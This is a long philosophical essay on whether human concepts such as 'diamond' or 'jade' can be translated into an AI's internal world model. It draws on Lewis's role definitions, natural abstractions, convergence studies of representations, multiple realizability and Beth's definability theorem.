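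Philosophers have since applied the method to colour, free will, causation and much else, under the name "Canberra plan", which began as mockery. Nolan's *Platitudes and Metaphysics*, drafted in 2005, describes it as first collecting the platitudes about a subject to define a role, then looking to the best theory of the world for whatever best fills that role. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a platitude. A strict list contains only claims that a person must accept to count as understanding the word, and these may be too few to single anything out. A generous list contains much of what people believe about the subject, including some errors.

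It may also matter whose beliefs go on the list. To "luck out" means to be lucky in North America but to be out of luck in Britain and Australia, so a list that mixed the two uses would describe nothing. One could weight the platitudes by how certain people are of each, or by how widely they share it, but Nolan calls the question of how to weight them vexed and says that judging between imperfect candidates is still more of an art than a science.

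Papineau argues that this vagueness is usually harmless. He sorts the assumptions about a term into those that definitely help to define it, those that perhaps do, and those that definitely don't. If only one thing satisfies the definite assumptions, and it also satisfies all the "perhaps" ones, then the term refers to that thing whichever "perhaps" assumptions we include in the definition. In the first version of the alarm, the window and the siren are enough to single out A. Adding the code to the definition doesn't change this, because A satisfies that condition too.

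The vagueness matters in the version where A ignores the code. If it is unclear whether the code belongs in the definition, it is indeterminate whether the alarm is ever alert. Papineau thinks something like this happened with electricity and caloric, the supposed substance of heat. Scientists once took each to be a fluid that flows between bodies, and later found that neither is. They kept the word "electricity" but concluded there is no caloric. He thinks the evidence didn't force this difference, which probably had more to do with whether the scientists wanted to present themselves as continuing a tradition or breaking with it. If he is right, even a perfect understanding of the AI's model wouldn't always tell us whether a human concept applies, and people would sometimes have to decide how to use the word.

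Near-realization gives a partial answer to Feyerabend. Momentum satisfies much of what medieval thinkers believed about impetus, but it doesn't push a body along. Whether "impetus" refers to momentum then depends on how close the fit has to be, so a difference in meaning doesn't settle it. Lewis allowed that some such questions have no definite answer. For example, he thought it indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", a phrase used by chemists who believed in phlogiston, refers to oxygen or to nothing.

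The method doesn't depend on platitudes giving words their meaning. Many philosophers think that "whale" refers to whales because of the word's causal history, whatever people believe about whales. Nolan points out that they can still use true beliefs about whales to look for the property those beliefs describe. If only animals with a certain kind of DNA fit the beliefs, then those animals are the whales. The owner of the vault could therefore use the method without settling how words get their meanings, as long as the platitudes about diamonds are mostly true and describe only one thing in the AI's model.

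### Conceptual roles in language models

The idea of defining concepts by their roles entered the debate about language models through the question of whether these models understand words. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean, because nothing connects its words to things. They imagined an octopus that learns to use words like "coconut" correctly by eavesdropping on two people's conversation, but might still be unable to pick out a coconut.

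Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, replied that meaning comes mostly from conceptual role, or how a system's concepts relate to one another. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants could use a scent as one. It would still be a stamp because of its connection with payment, letters and delivery. Similarly, most people can't say what force ultimately is, but they understand the word partly through the equation f = ma, which connects force with mass and acceleration.

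Piantadosi and Hill argued that a network can learn such relations from text because human concepts shaped the text, much as a person can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They did not claim that the models of 2022 had fully human concepts, and they treated reference to things as one optional part of a word's role. They also concluded that nobody can tell what a network's internal states mean from its architecture or training data alone, so researchers have to examine how those states relate to one another.

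Lewis uses a role to find something else, such as state A, which a technician can also describe in electrical terms. Words we already understand, such as "window", connect the role to the world. Piantadosi and Hill, by contrast, treat the role as most of the meaning. A network could have all the right relations among "diamond", "vault" and "thief" and still have no state that depends on whether a particular diamond is in a particular vault.

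Several replies concern this missing connection. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that conceptual-role accounts suit logical words best. The rules for drawing conclusions to and from sentences with "and" may well be all there is to its meaning, but "diamond", unlike "and", refers to something in the world. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) grants for the sake of argument that language models reproduce the form of human conceptual roles, but denies that this gives their states the same meaning, because human roles rest on sensory and bodily experience and on shared norms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the dispute as one between internalists, who locate meaning in relations among concepts, and externalists, who think it requires things like acting in the world and taking part in a community.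 Externalists can accept Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's finding that Llama-2 models represent places and times internally, and still deny that the models' words have meaning.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) gives norms a central place and applies the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of language. Brandom also explains meaning by role, but he means a role in a social practice. Speakers take on a commitment when they assert something, and they keep track of what others have committed themselves to and are entitled to say. If Brandom is right, researchers can't discover what a word means by examining internal mechanisms alone.

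Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, list further problems:

- If a concept's meaning depends on all its relations, any change in one part of the network could alter every meaning in it.
- It is hard to see how relations among symbols alone could determine the conditions under which a sentence is true.
- Ned Block, whose version of the theory Piantadosi and Hill drew on, required roles to connect sensory inputs with behaviour, and language models don't have either in any straightforward sense.

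Some of these objections matter much less for translation than for whether language models understand. State A has no experiences and makes no commitments, but the technician can still use it to find out whether the alarm is alert. The worry that every meaning depends on every other would be serious if translation required an exact match of roles, but Lewis allowed inexact matches.

Block's requirement does carry over, because the technician could identify A only through its connections to windows, the siren and the code. These connections are causal, so a researcher who finds a network state that is usually on when a diamond is present would also have to change that state and check that the right effects follow, as in tests of causal abstraction.

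## The view that good models share our concepts

Lewis's method can find a counterpart for "diamond" only if something in the AI's model plays the diamond role. Optimists expect that something usually will. They think any system that predicts the world well will end up with variables close to ours, because the world makes some variables much more useful than others. Bridge laws would then exist, and most would be short. "The diamond is present" might correspond to one or two variables, so nobody would have to define it in terms of the positions of carbon atoms.

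Part of the case for optimism is how children learn words. There are about 10³⁰ black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels, and so roughly 2^(10³⁰) ways to sort them into "dog" and "not dog". Yet a child can learn a new word from a few examples. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, infer that babies do nearly all the work of finding things a word might refer to before they hear the word. If different people find the same candidates by looking at the world, an AI might find them too.

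### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of the research, separates two claims that people sometimes confuse. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions can be described well mathematically as functions of redundant or conserved information, and it could be false even if the universality hypothesis is true.

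Wentworth's leading example, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, is a gas in a box. The molecules move chaotically, so every collision magnifies any uncertainty about their positions and speeds. After a short time, almost the only useful information left from an earlier measurement is the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Wentworth calls this a "territory-first" argument because it depends on the gas and hardly at all on who is observing it. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all lose the same details. A "mind-first" argument would start from how minds work and explain why they use such variables. He regards both arguments as unfinished.

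If he is right about the gas, an AI that predicts its behaviour will need something equivalent to temperature, and the bridge law will be as short as the one physicists already use.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that helps explain what we observe but that we don't observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent by two conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observable parts of the world, such as the molecules in two well-separated regions of a flask, and let Λ be a latent variable.

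- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature comes close to satisfying both conditions. We can estimate it very precisely from either region, and once we know it, the details of one region give us almost no further information about the details of the other. A complete list of the molecules in both regions would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because nobody could recover the whole list from one region. A constant would satisfy redundancy, but it would fail mediation because it carries none of the information that the regions share. A natural latent contains all the information that the parts share and nothing else.

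Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on the choice of parts. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, meaning its long-run share of heads. Given the bias, the tosses are independent, so mediation holds. But a single toss reveals very little about the bias, so redundancy fails if each toss is a part. Suppose instead that X₁ is the first thousand tosses and X₂ is the next thousand. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, each batch will contain about 700 heads, and either batch will usually give the bias to within about 0.03. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent over the two batches.

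### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure of expressing its latent variable in terms of another agent's. Here the first agent can be a person with latent Λ, and the second an AI with latent Λ′. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The person and the AI divide the observations into the same parts, X₁ and X₂.
- They assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
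- Each one's latent satisfies mediation.

Under these assumptions, the person can be sure that Λ is a function of Λ′, whatever latent the AI uses, if and only if Λ is a natural latent.

Naturalness is enough to make Λ a function of the AI's latent Λ′. Given any value of Λ′, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, both are equal to Λ, which must then be independent of itself. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it cannot vary, so each value of Λ′ allows just one value of Λ. Therefore Λ = g(Λ′) for some function g, which is a piece of the correspondence map c.

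The proof of the converse is shorter. The AI might use X₁ itself as its latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. The person's guarantee has to cover that case, so X₁ must determine Λ. By the same argument X₂ must also determine Λ, so Λ satisfies the redundancy condition.

It follows that any two natural latents over the same parts are functions of each other, so they can differ only in how they express the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

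The theorem proves that a bridge law exists but doesn't limit its length. If the AI's latent is a raw record of every molecule in one region, g is the entire calculation of the temperature from those molecules. Optimists must therefore also claim that the AI computes the temperature at some point in its processing. Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitions for expecting this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that can pass only limited information from one stage to the next should tend to keep it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that must work without relying on any single input should tend to track it.

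Assuming equal predictions is also restrictive, since people want an AI partly because it predicts better than they do. The two agents may disagree about everything except X₁ and X₂, but then the guarantee covers only concepts about those parts.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

Few interesting latents satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let δ be the amount by which the AI's latent falls short of mediation, and let ε be the most uncertainty about Λ that remains, on average, after someone sees one of the parts. Then

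H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ δ + 2ε,

where the left-hand side is the average uncertainty about the person's latent for someone who knows the AI's. Small errors in the conditions can cause only a small average error in the translation.

In the worked example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One agent thinks in terms of the bias, and the other cares only whether heads or tails came up more often in the first thousand tosses. The second thousand usually has the same majority, and seeing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, where either majority is plausible. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so δ is zero, and the theorem limits the uncertainty about the majority, given the bias, to about 0.12 bits. A more careful version of the proof halves this limit.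 The bound loosens as the number of parts grows, so it helps to group many observations into two large batches.

Because these errors are averages, they can be small even when the translation fails in the cases that matter most. Suppose the vault is empty on half of all nights, and the footage is accurate except on one night in a thousand, when a thief has taken the diamond and faked the picture. Let X₁ and X₂ be two clips from the same night. The diamond's presence then satisfies both conditions to within about 0.01 bits. But "the picture shows a diamond" satisfies them exactly, and knowing it leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. An AI that tracked only the picture would meet the theorem's guarantee, yet the translated answer would be wrong on the night of the theft.

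### Which human concepts qualify

Two parts have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either part, and the parts are independent once we know its value. Many pairs have no such quantity, even approximately. "Diamond" looks promising, because any sizeable piece of a diamond has the same arrangement of carbon atoms. "Dog" is harder, because we can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, although we could from a piece of tissue large enough to contain DNA. "Theft" is harder still, because it depends on who owned the stone, who moved it and whether they had permission. Someone could examine either the stone or the thief in great detail without learning that a theft took place. Researchers are still looking for a weaker form of redundancy that would cover concepts like these.

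The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore goes well beyond the theorem. Two parts of it remain conjectures: that most concepts people ask about are natural latents, and that trained systems represent them in a form we could easily read. Experiments on neural networks offer some evidence about the second.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either should come to represent the same underlying world.

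To test this, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the ten pictures that the vision model represented most similarly to it, and the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly to its caption. They scored each picture by the fraction of listed captions that belonged to listed pictures, so two matches out of ten scored 0.2. The average score would be 1 if the lists always matched and about 0.01 if they were unrelated.

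Language models that predicted text better had higher agreement scores, but the scores reached only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this reflected strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were also more alike.

They suggested three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also proved convergence in an idealized world where each event produces exactly one observation of each kind, and each observation reveals exactly one event. Consider a network trained to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together. In such a world, the best network of this kind measures their similarity, up to a constant, by

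log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which is large when a and b occur together more often than chance would predict. Replacing every picture with its own unique sentence leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so a vision model and a language model would arrive at the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't match up in this way. Huh and colleagues themselves pointed out that no image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

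### What the retests found

Larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some measures rise with the number of dimensions in a representation, even when two models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer described the pictures, repeated the whole analysis many times, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

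Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and a global measure, which compares the pattern of similarities among all the items, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better models increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

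The global part of that conclusion is in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the score for the best match over many layers can remove the global trend, so global convergence may still be happening. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between their results hard to interpret.

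A more serious problem for the 2024 result is that an item's nearest neighbours among only 1,024 pictures may not be much like it. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with one about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. When the researchers set the neighbourhood at one percent of the collection, the overlap between vision and language held steady. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently.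 The most recent of 55 language models also no longer followed the 2024 trend when the researchers measured ability by reasoning tests.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) that caption quality explains some of this. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.66 for detailed captions written by people, but 0.46 for Wikipedia's captions. For a set of short synthetic captions it was 0.26, which could be due to chance. With better captions, the overlap rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with agreement.

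In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations. They traced this to the data and don't expect larger models to close the remaining gap.

Agreement on broad categories might be enough to find out whether there is a gemstone on the pedestal. But whether the stone is the original or a good replica depends on the kind of fine distinction on which vision and language models differ. These experiments also compare models with one another, so they don't show which internal state corresponds to which human concept, although researchers have translated between the representations of different text models without paired examples.

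### Does the gas choose its own variables?

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis dispute even the example of the gas. To get from molecules to temperature and entropy, physicists use coarse-graining, which means treating many detailed states as one. The critics argue that the laws of physics don't determine which states to group together. Ludwig Boltzmann's definition of entropy, for instance, counts the detailed states that fit a given coarse description, so its value depends on the description. Suppose a flask contains both helium-3 and helium-4. Someone who can't tell the isotopes apart will group the states differently from someone who can, and will calculate a different entropy. If observers have such choices with a gas, they presumably have more with diamonds and thefts. (Some critics add that the limits connecting physical theories can involve abrupt changes of ontology.)

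Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, raised a related objection with Wentworth. Pressure is useful to us because we care about large-scale patterns, but it might be useless to someone who cared only about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth replied that pressure would still be natural for that person. To predict the particle's later position from earlier data about the gas, they would rely on the usual variables, because these summarize nearly all the information in the earlier state about a sufficiently later one.

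This is a good answer to the claim that natural abstractions depend on our goals. The claim that they depend on our measurements is harder to answer. In classical mechanics, the exact state of an isolated gas at one time determines its exact state at any later time. An observer with perfect measurements and unlimited computing power would therefore find that the natural latent between the two times is the complete list of the particles' positions and velocities. Temperature becomes the natural latent only when the measurements contain some error. Every real observer makes errors, though, and because the motion is chaotic, even a tiny error is enough if the observer waits long enough.

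The isotope example is weaker evidence against shared concepts than it seems. In a well-mixed gas, the proportion of helium-3 is nearly the same in every region, so it is part of the natural latent for anyone who can detect it. An observer who can't tell the isotopes apart misses this proportion but hasn't adopted a rival to temperature. By the theorem, two observers who agree on X₁ and X₂ can differ only in how they label the result. The critics are right that observers have a choice, but they make it earlier, when they decide what to measure and how to divide it up.

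### A shared world or shared data

The other main objection is to the evidence from neural networks, which might agree with each other because they have all learned human habits of description. People took the photographs and wrote the text that these networks learn from, and chose subjects that interested them. Koepke and colleagues consider agreement on broad categories unsurprising, given how much internet data overlaps.

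Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) reports both sides. Phillip Isola, the 2024 paper's senior author, says the models agree because text and images are "both shadows of the same world". Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, replies that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. He says much of what we encounter is hard to translate, which is why people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

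Networks trained on the same data might agree only because they have learned the same quirks, so agreement between networks trained on different data is better evidence for Isola's view. Agreement across different kinds of data is even better evidence, though a caption and its photograph are far from independent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts the modest claim that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, but objects to the further inference to a single underlying reality. Huh and colleagues had conceded that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could produce convergence on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

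The critics' explanation is partly good news for translating human questions, because an AI trained on human photographs and text might share many of our concepts whether or not they are natural in Wentworth's sense. But the agreement would depend on the training data, and a predictor that learned only from the vault's sensors and machinery might not share our concepts. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies convergence among models that predict how actions change their surroundings. These models are closer to that predictor than models of captioned pictures are. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare systems trained on data that people had neither selected nor described.

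## Multiple realizability and concepts with many machine counterparts

An AI that predicts the world better than people do will probably draw distinctions that people don't. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in composition and crystal structure. People took them for one mineral until the French mineralogist Alexis Damour distinguished them in 1863. An AI might have a variable for each mineral and none for jade. So even if good predictors share much of our picture of the world, one human concept can correspond to a list of machine concepts. For concepts like "money" or "pain", the list might never end. Some philosophers have used such lists to argue that many sciences do not reduce to physics.

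### Pain in mammals and octopuses

In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. Putnam argued in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) that, for pain, this would require a single physical-chemical state that organisms are in when, and only when, they feel pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be capable of that state, and creatures that can't feel pain would have to be incapable of it. Putnam thought it very unlikely that such a state exists. The theory also covered every mental state, so, as he wrote in a passage reproduced in *Putnam on identity theory*, it fails if even one psychological term applies to both a mammal and an octopus but has a different physical correlate in each.

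Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. A functional state is defined by its role, so an octopus and a person could share it, much as two computers with different circuits can run the same program. Lewis also defined pain by its role, but he took the word "pain" to refer to whatever state fills that role in a given kind of creature.

Defenders of the view that pain is a brain state could reply that pain is the human state or the octopus state or the reptile state, and so on. Putnam dismissed this reply as ad hoc and not worth taking seriously, but he didn't explain why.

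### Gresham's law and Fodor's diagram

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) considered the sciences other than basic physics, such as psychology and economics, which he called special sciences. His main example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people spend the one with less silver and hoard the other. Fodor accepted that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some dollar bills, and some signing a cheque. He concluded that any physical description covering them all must be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of alternatives joined by "or".

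Suppose a law of economics states that events of type S₁ bring about events of type S₂. On the strict view of reduction that Fodor attacked, S₁ and S₂ each have a single physical counterpart, and a physical law connects the two. He expected to find something looser, which he drew as a diagram:

| | Cause | | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special science | S₁ | → (a law) | S₂ |
| Bridge statements | ↕ | | ↕ |
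| Physics | P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ | → (perhaps true, but not a law) | Q₁ or Q₂ or … or Qₙ |

The vertical arrows mean "if and only if". If the economic law has no exceptions, each physical alternative on the left leads to one on the right by a law of its own, such as P₁ → Q₁, so whenever any of the Ps occurs, one of the Qs will too. Fodor denied that this combined statement is a law. He accepted as laws that sunlight makes green plants synthesize carbohydrates and that friction causes heat, but not that "sunlight on plants or friction" causes "carbohydrate synthesis or heat". In his view laws connect natural kinds, and a list of unrelated alternatives, or disjunctive kind, isn't a natural kind. He admitted that this reasoning is circular, because he also explained natural kinds as the categories that appear in laws.

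The diagram also shows why economic laws have exceptions. If some form of money, P′, has no lawful connection to any of the Qs, Gresham's law fails for that money even though no physical law is broken. An AI with a detailed enough model could therefore predict exceptions that an economist would miss.

Fodor's conclusion matters less for answering questions than for unifying science. The vault's owner wants to know only whether a payment took place last night, and a true list of the physical forms of payment would settle that even if the list appeared in no law. But the list would be hard to get. Fodor thought that only brute enumeration could convince anyone that the list was right, and a genuine bridge law would also have to cover every form of money that people could possibly use.

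### What samples of jade can teach

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted that mental states have many realizers but argued that Fodor had drawn the wrong conclusion from this. Suppose people examine millions of pieces of jade, find them all green, and then learn from their records that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, the other mineral called jade, so they shouldn't regard "jade is green" as well confirmed.

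Philosophers call a category projectible if observed members support predictions about unobserved ones. Kim argued that mixed categories can't be projectible in general, because otherwise evidence would be far too easy to get. A thousand black ravens fit the claim that ravens are black, but they also fit the claim that everything that is a raven or a swan is black. If they confirmed the second claim, they would confirm that swans are black. A category described with "or" can still be projectible. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet we can learn a good deal about the others from African emeralds, because emeralds are alike wherever they come from.

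Kim then applied the argument to pain. If pain occurs exactly when something on a very mixed list occurs, pain should be as unfit for laws as the list. Psychologists who confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious would have no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains work quite differently. Kim concluded that psychology would split into separate theories for humans, reptiles and Martians, whereas Fodor had wanted to show that psychology is a science in its own right.

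Fodor replied in 1997 that psychological generalizations do hold across very different physical systems, though he admitted that he couldn't explain why. *Why is there anything except physics?* (Loewer 2009) takes its title from a question Fodor asked in defending himself against Kim. Loewer objects that Fodor wavers between a claim about what we can know and a claim about what the world is like.

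Kim's point about evidence applies to translation whichever of them is right about pain. Suppose researchers show an AI a thousand pieces of jade and look for a variable that is on for all of them and off for other stones. If all thousand are jadeite, the AI's jadeite variable will pass the test. Researchers who then translate "jade" as that variable will conclude that a vault full of nephrite contains no jade, and testing on more jadeite won't reveal the mistake.

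### The jade in the vault

Suppose that in 1763, a century before Damour's discovery, someone locks a lump of jade in the vault. The lump is jadeite, and one of the AI's plans would turn it into nephrite by replacing its sodium and aluminium with calcium and magnesium. The AI's model represents the change exactly. The owner asks whether the jade will still be in the vault.

A map built from jadeite samples gives the answer "no". A map that sends both minerals to "jade" gives "yes", which seems the better translation. Kim points out that English speakers have a concept of jade even though no single mineral corresponds to it, because they apply the word by shared criteria such as hardness and colour, which both minerals meet.

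But the owner asked about *the* jade, and it is unclear whether a particular lump survives having so much of its material replaced. The owner might also care about something that only jadeite has. Fine jadeite now sells for far more than nephrite, for example. "Yes" would then be true but leave out what matters most to the owner. The owner couldn't have avoided this by asking a more careful question, because in 1763 nobody knew that "jade" was ambiguous. The AI could mention that the stone has changed, although such a warning is hard to word for someone who lacks the concepts.

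### Reductions that hold in one domain

Lewis answered Putnam in a book review of 1969. He saw nothing odd in pain being one state in people and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be one number this week and a different one last week. Kim gave this idea a more exact form. For a species S, a mental property M and a physical property P, the bridge law is

S → (M ↔ P).

In other words, members of that species have M exactly when they have P. With one such law for each mental property, scientists could derive the psychology of that species from its physiology. Kim suspected that reductions are usually local in this way, even in areas where people assume a single general one. Temperature supports his suspicion, because the bridge law for the flask equates temperature with the mean kinetic energy of molecules, but a box that contains radiation and no molecules also has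 a temperature.

One objection is that even a bridge law restricted to one species may be too broad, since brains differ between people and change with age and injury. Kim replied that one can always restrict the law further, if necessary to a few individuals at one time, though at some point the research stops being worth doing. Trained networks raise the same problem, because a bridge law for one network may fail for another.

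Ned Block objected that local reductions leave out what the pains of dogs and people have in common. Kim answered that those pains share the same role, which is also all that a functionalist like Putnam could say.

The owner of the vault could also use a local bridge law, which says that in this vault jade is present exactly when jadeite is. This law would fail if a plan turned the jadeite into nephrite, because the vault would still contain jade but no jadeite. Anyone who relies on a local law therefore needs a way to check that it applies to the current case.

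### Sober's defence of disjunctive laws

Sober (1999) argued in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* that a list of alternatives can be part of an explanation. If every P leads by law to a Q, and the bridge statements in Fodor's diagram are true, then the economic law follows. Sober wrote that this derivation makes the law less mysterious to him, however many times it uses "or".

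Sober also doubted that anyone can say clearly which laws are disjunctive. Water at a certain pressure boils at any temperature above 100 °C. One could list these temperatures as 101 °C, 102 °C and so on, but "above" is a convenient abbreviation. Scientists could likewise use a single letter for all the physical forms of money. Sober accepted that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas wampum and cheques work in different ways, but he saw no reason why this difference should prevent a law from containing a list.

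Putnam gave another argument in a 1975 paper. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide fits through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam thought the sizes and shapes explain this and the positions of the atoms don't. Sober replied that an account of the atoms still explains it, even if it gives more detail than people want. He considered the choice between generality and depth a matter of taste.

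Depth can also change the answer. If a property P has two realizers, A₁ and A₂, the probability that P leads to some result R is a weighted average:

Pr(R | P) = Pr(R | A₁) Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(R | A₂) Pr(A₂ | P).

In Sober's example, cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens, one more dangerous than the other. The same calculation works for jade. Suppose that 20 percent of jadeite pieces chip when dropped but only 5 percent of nephrite pieces do, and that 90 percent of pieces are jadeite. A dealer who can't tell the minerals apart will put the risk at 18.5 percent. An AI that knows which mineral a piece is can give the better figure of 20 or 5 percent. The dealer's figure would also drop to 12.5 percent if nephrite's share of the trade rose to half, even though neither mineral had changed.

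Ross, who examines Sober's use of causal explanation, reports that Sober's paper won considerable praise and that the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield thought it had "definitively refuted" the argument against reduction. The paper is less helpful to the owner of the vault, because Sober was defending reducibility in principle, which doesn't require anyone to know the complete list of realizers. The owner needs that list, or at least a way to tell whether a new item belongs on it.

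A bare list of a concept's machine counterparts doesn't describe what they have in common. Sober remarked that it would be a joke to say pineapples and prime numbers have something in common because each is "a pineapple or a prime number". He thought this showed only that a list may fail to describe a pattern, not that it fails to explain it. But a translator has to describe things in human terms. To decide whether a new token is money, it helps to know that people accept money as payment. Lewis defined concepts by roles of this kind.

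### How common are real cases?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* mentions electronic states in computers and green slime in extraterrestrials as supposed realizers of pain, but notes that some reductionists now question whether multiple realizability is real. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argued in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that clear cases are much rarer than philosophers have assumed. In their view, two things count as different realizers only if they do the same job in relevantly different ways. In Shapiro's example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one may pull the cork in the same way, so the metal is irrelevant. A two-winged corkscrew and a single-lever waiter's corkscrew are better candidates for different realizers.

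One case they examined came from experiments on newborn ferrets. Neuroscientists rerouted the animals' visual nerves to a part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets learned to see with it. This is weaker evidence than it first seems that the same ability can have different physical bases, because the rerouted area developed much of the organization of a normal visual area, and the ferrets saw less sharply than usual.

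Shapiro had argued that if two realizers work in the same way, they aren't really different, and if they work in different ways, few interesting laws will cover both. Rosenberg (2001) replied that Shapiro had overlooked the main source of multiple realization in nature, natural selection, which favours useful effects whatever structure produces them.

Polger and Shapiro's doubts give some hope that concepts such as vision have fewer counterparts than Fodor expected. They don't help much with money, since wampum and cheques plainly work differently. Rosenberg's reply may also apply to AI, because ordinary training rewards a network for its outputs, so networks with many different internal structures can do equally well.

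### When a definition must exist

Higher-level facts supervene on lower-level ones if the higher-level facts can't differ unless the lower-level facts do. For example, the location of jade supervenes on the locations of jadeite and nephrite. Even Fodor thought that each monetary exchange is a physical event, and many who reject reduction hold that economic facts supervene on physical ones. This may seem to imply that a physical definition of money must exist, even if nobody has found it.

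Evert Beth proved in 1953 that this inference is valid under a strong condition. It applies to first-order theories, which make general claims about things using words like "all", "some", "and" and "not". In logic, a *model* of a theory is any collection of things, with their properties and relations, of which the theory is true. Let T be a theory that contains the AI's terms and one human term, J for jade. Suppose that whenever two models of T contain the same things and agree on all the AI's terms, they also agree on which things are J. Then there is a finite formula φ, written only in the AI's terms, such that T implies

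for every x, J(x) ↔ φ(x).

If T states that jadeite and nephrite are jade and that nothing else is, φ(x) is simply "x is jadeite or x is nephrite".

A well-known later proof of the theorem starts with a copy of T in which a new term J′ replaces J. Since the AI's terms fix what is jade, T and its copy together imply that anything that is J is also J′. A proof of this is finite, so it uses only finitely many claims from T and its copy. We can arrange these claims into two first-order statements, with J only in the first and J′ only in the second, so that the first implies the second. William Craig showed in 1957 that when one first-order statement implies another, some statement in their shared vocabulary follows from the first and implies the second. In this case, that statement contains only the AI's terms. Given T and its copy, anything that is J satisfies it, and anything that satisfies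 it is J′. Since J′ is just J under another name, the statement is the φ we wanted.

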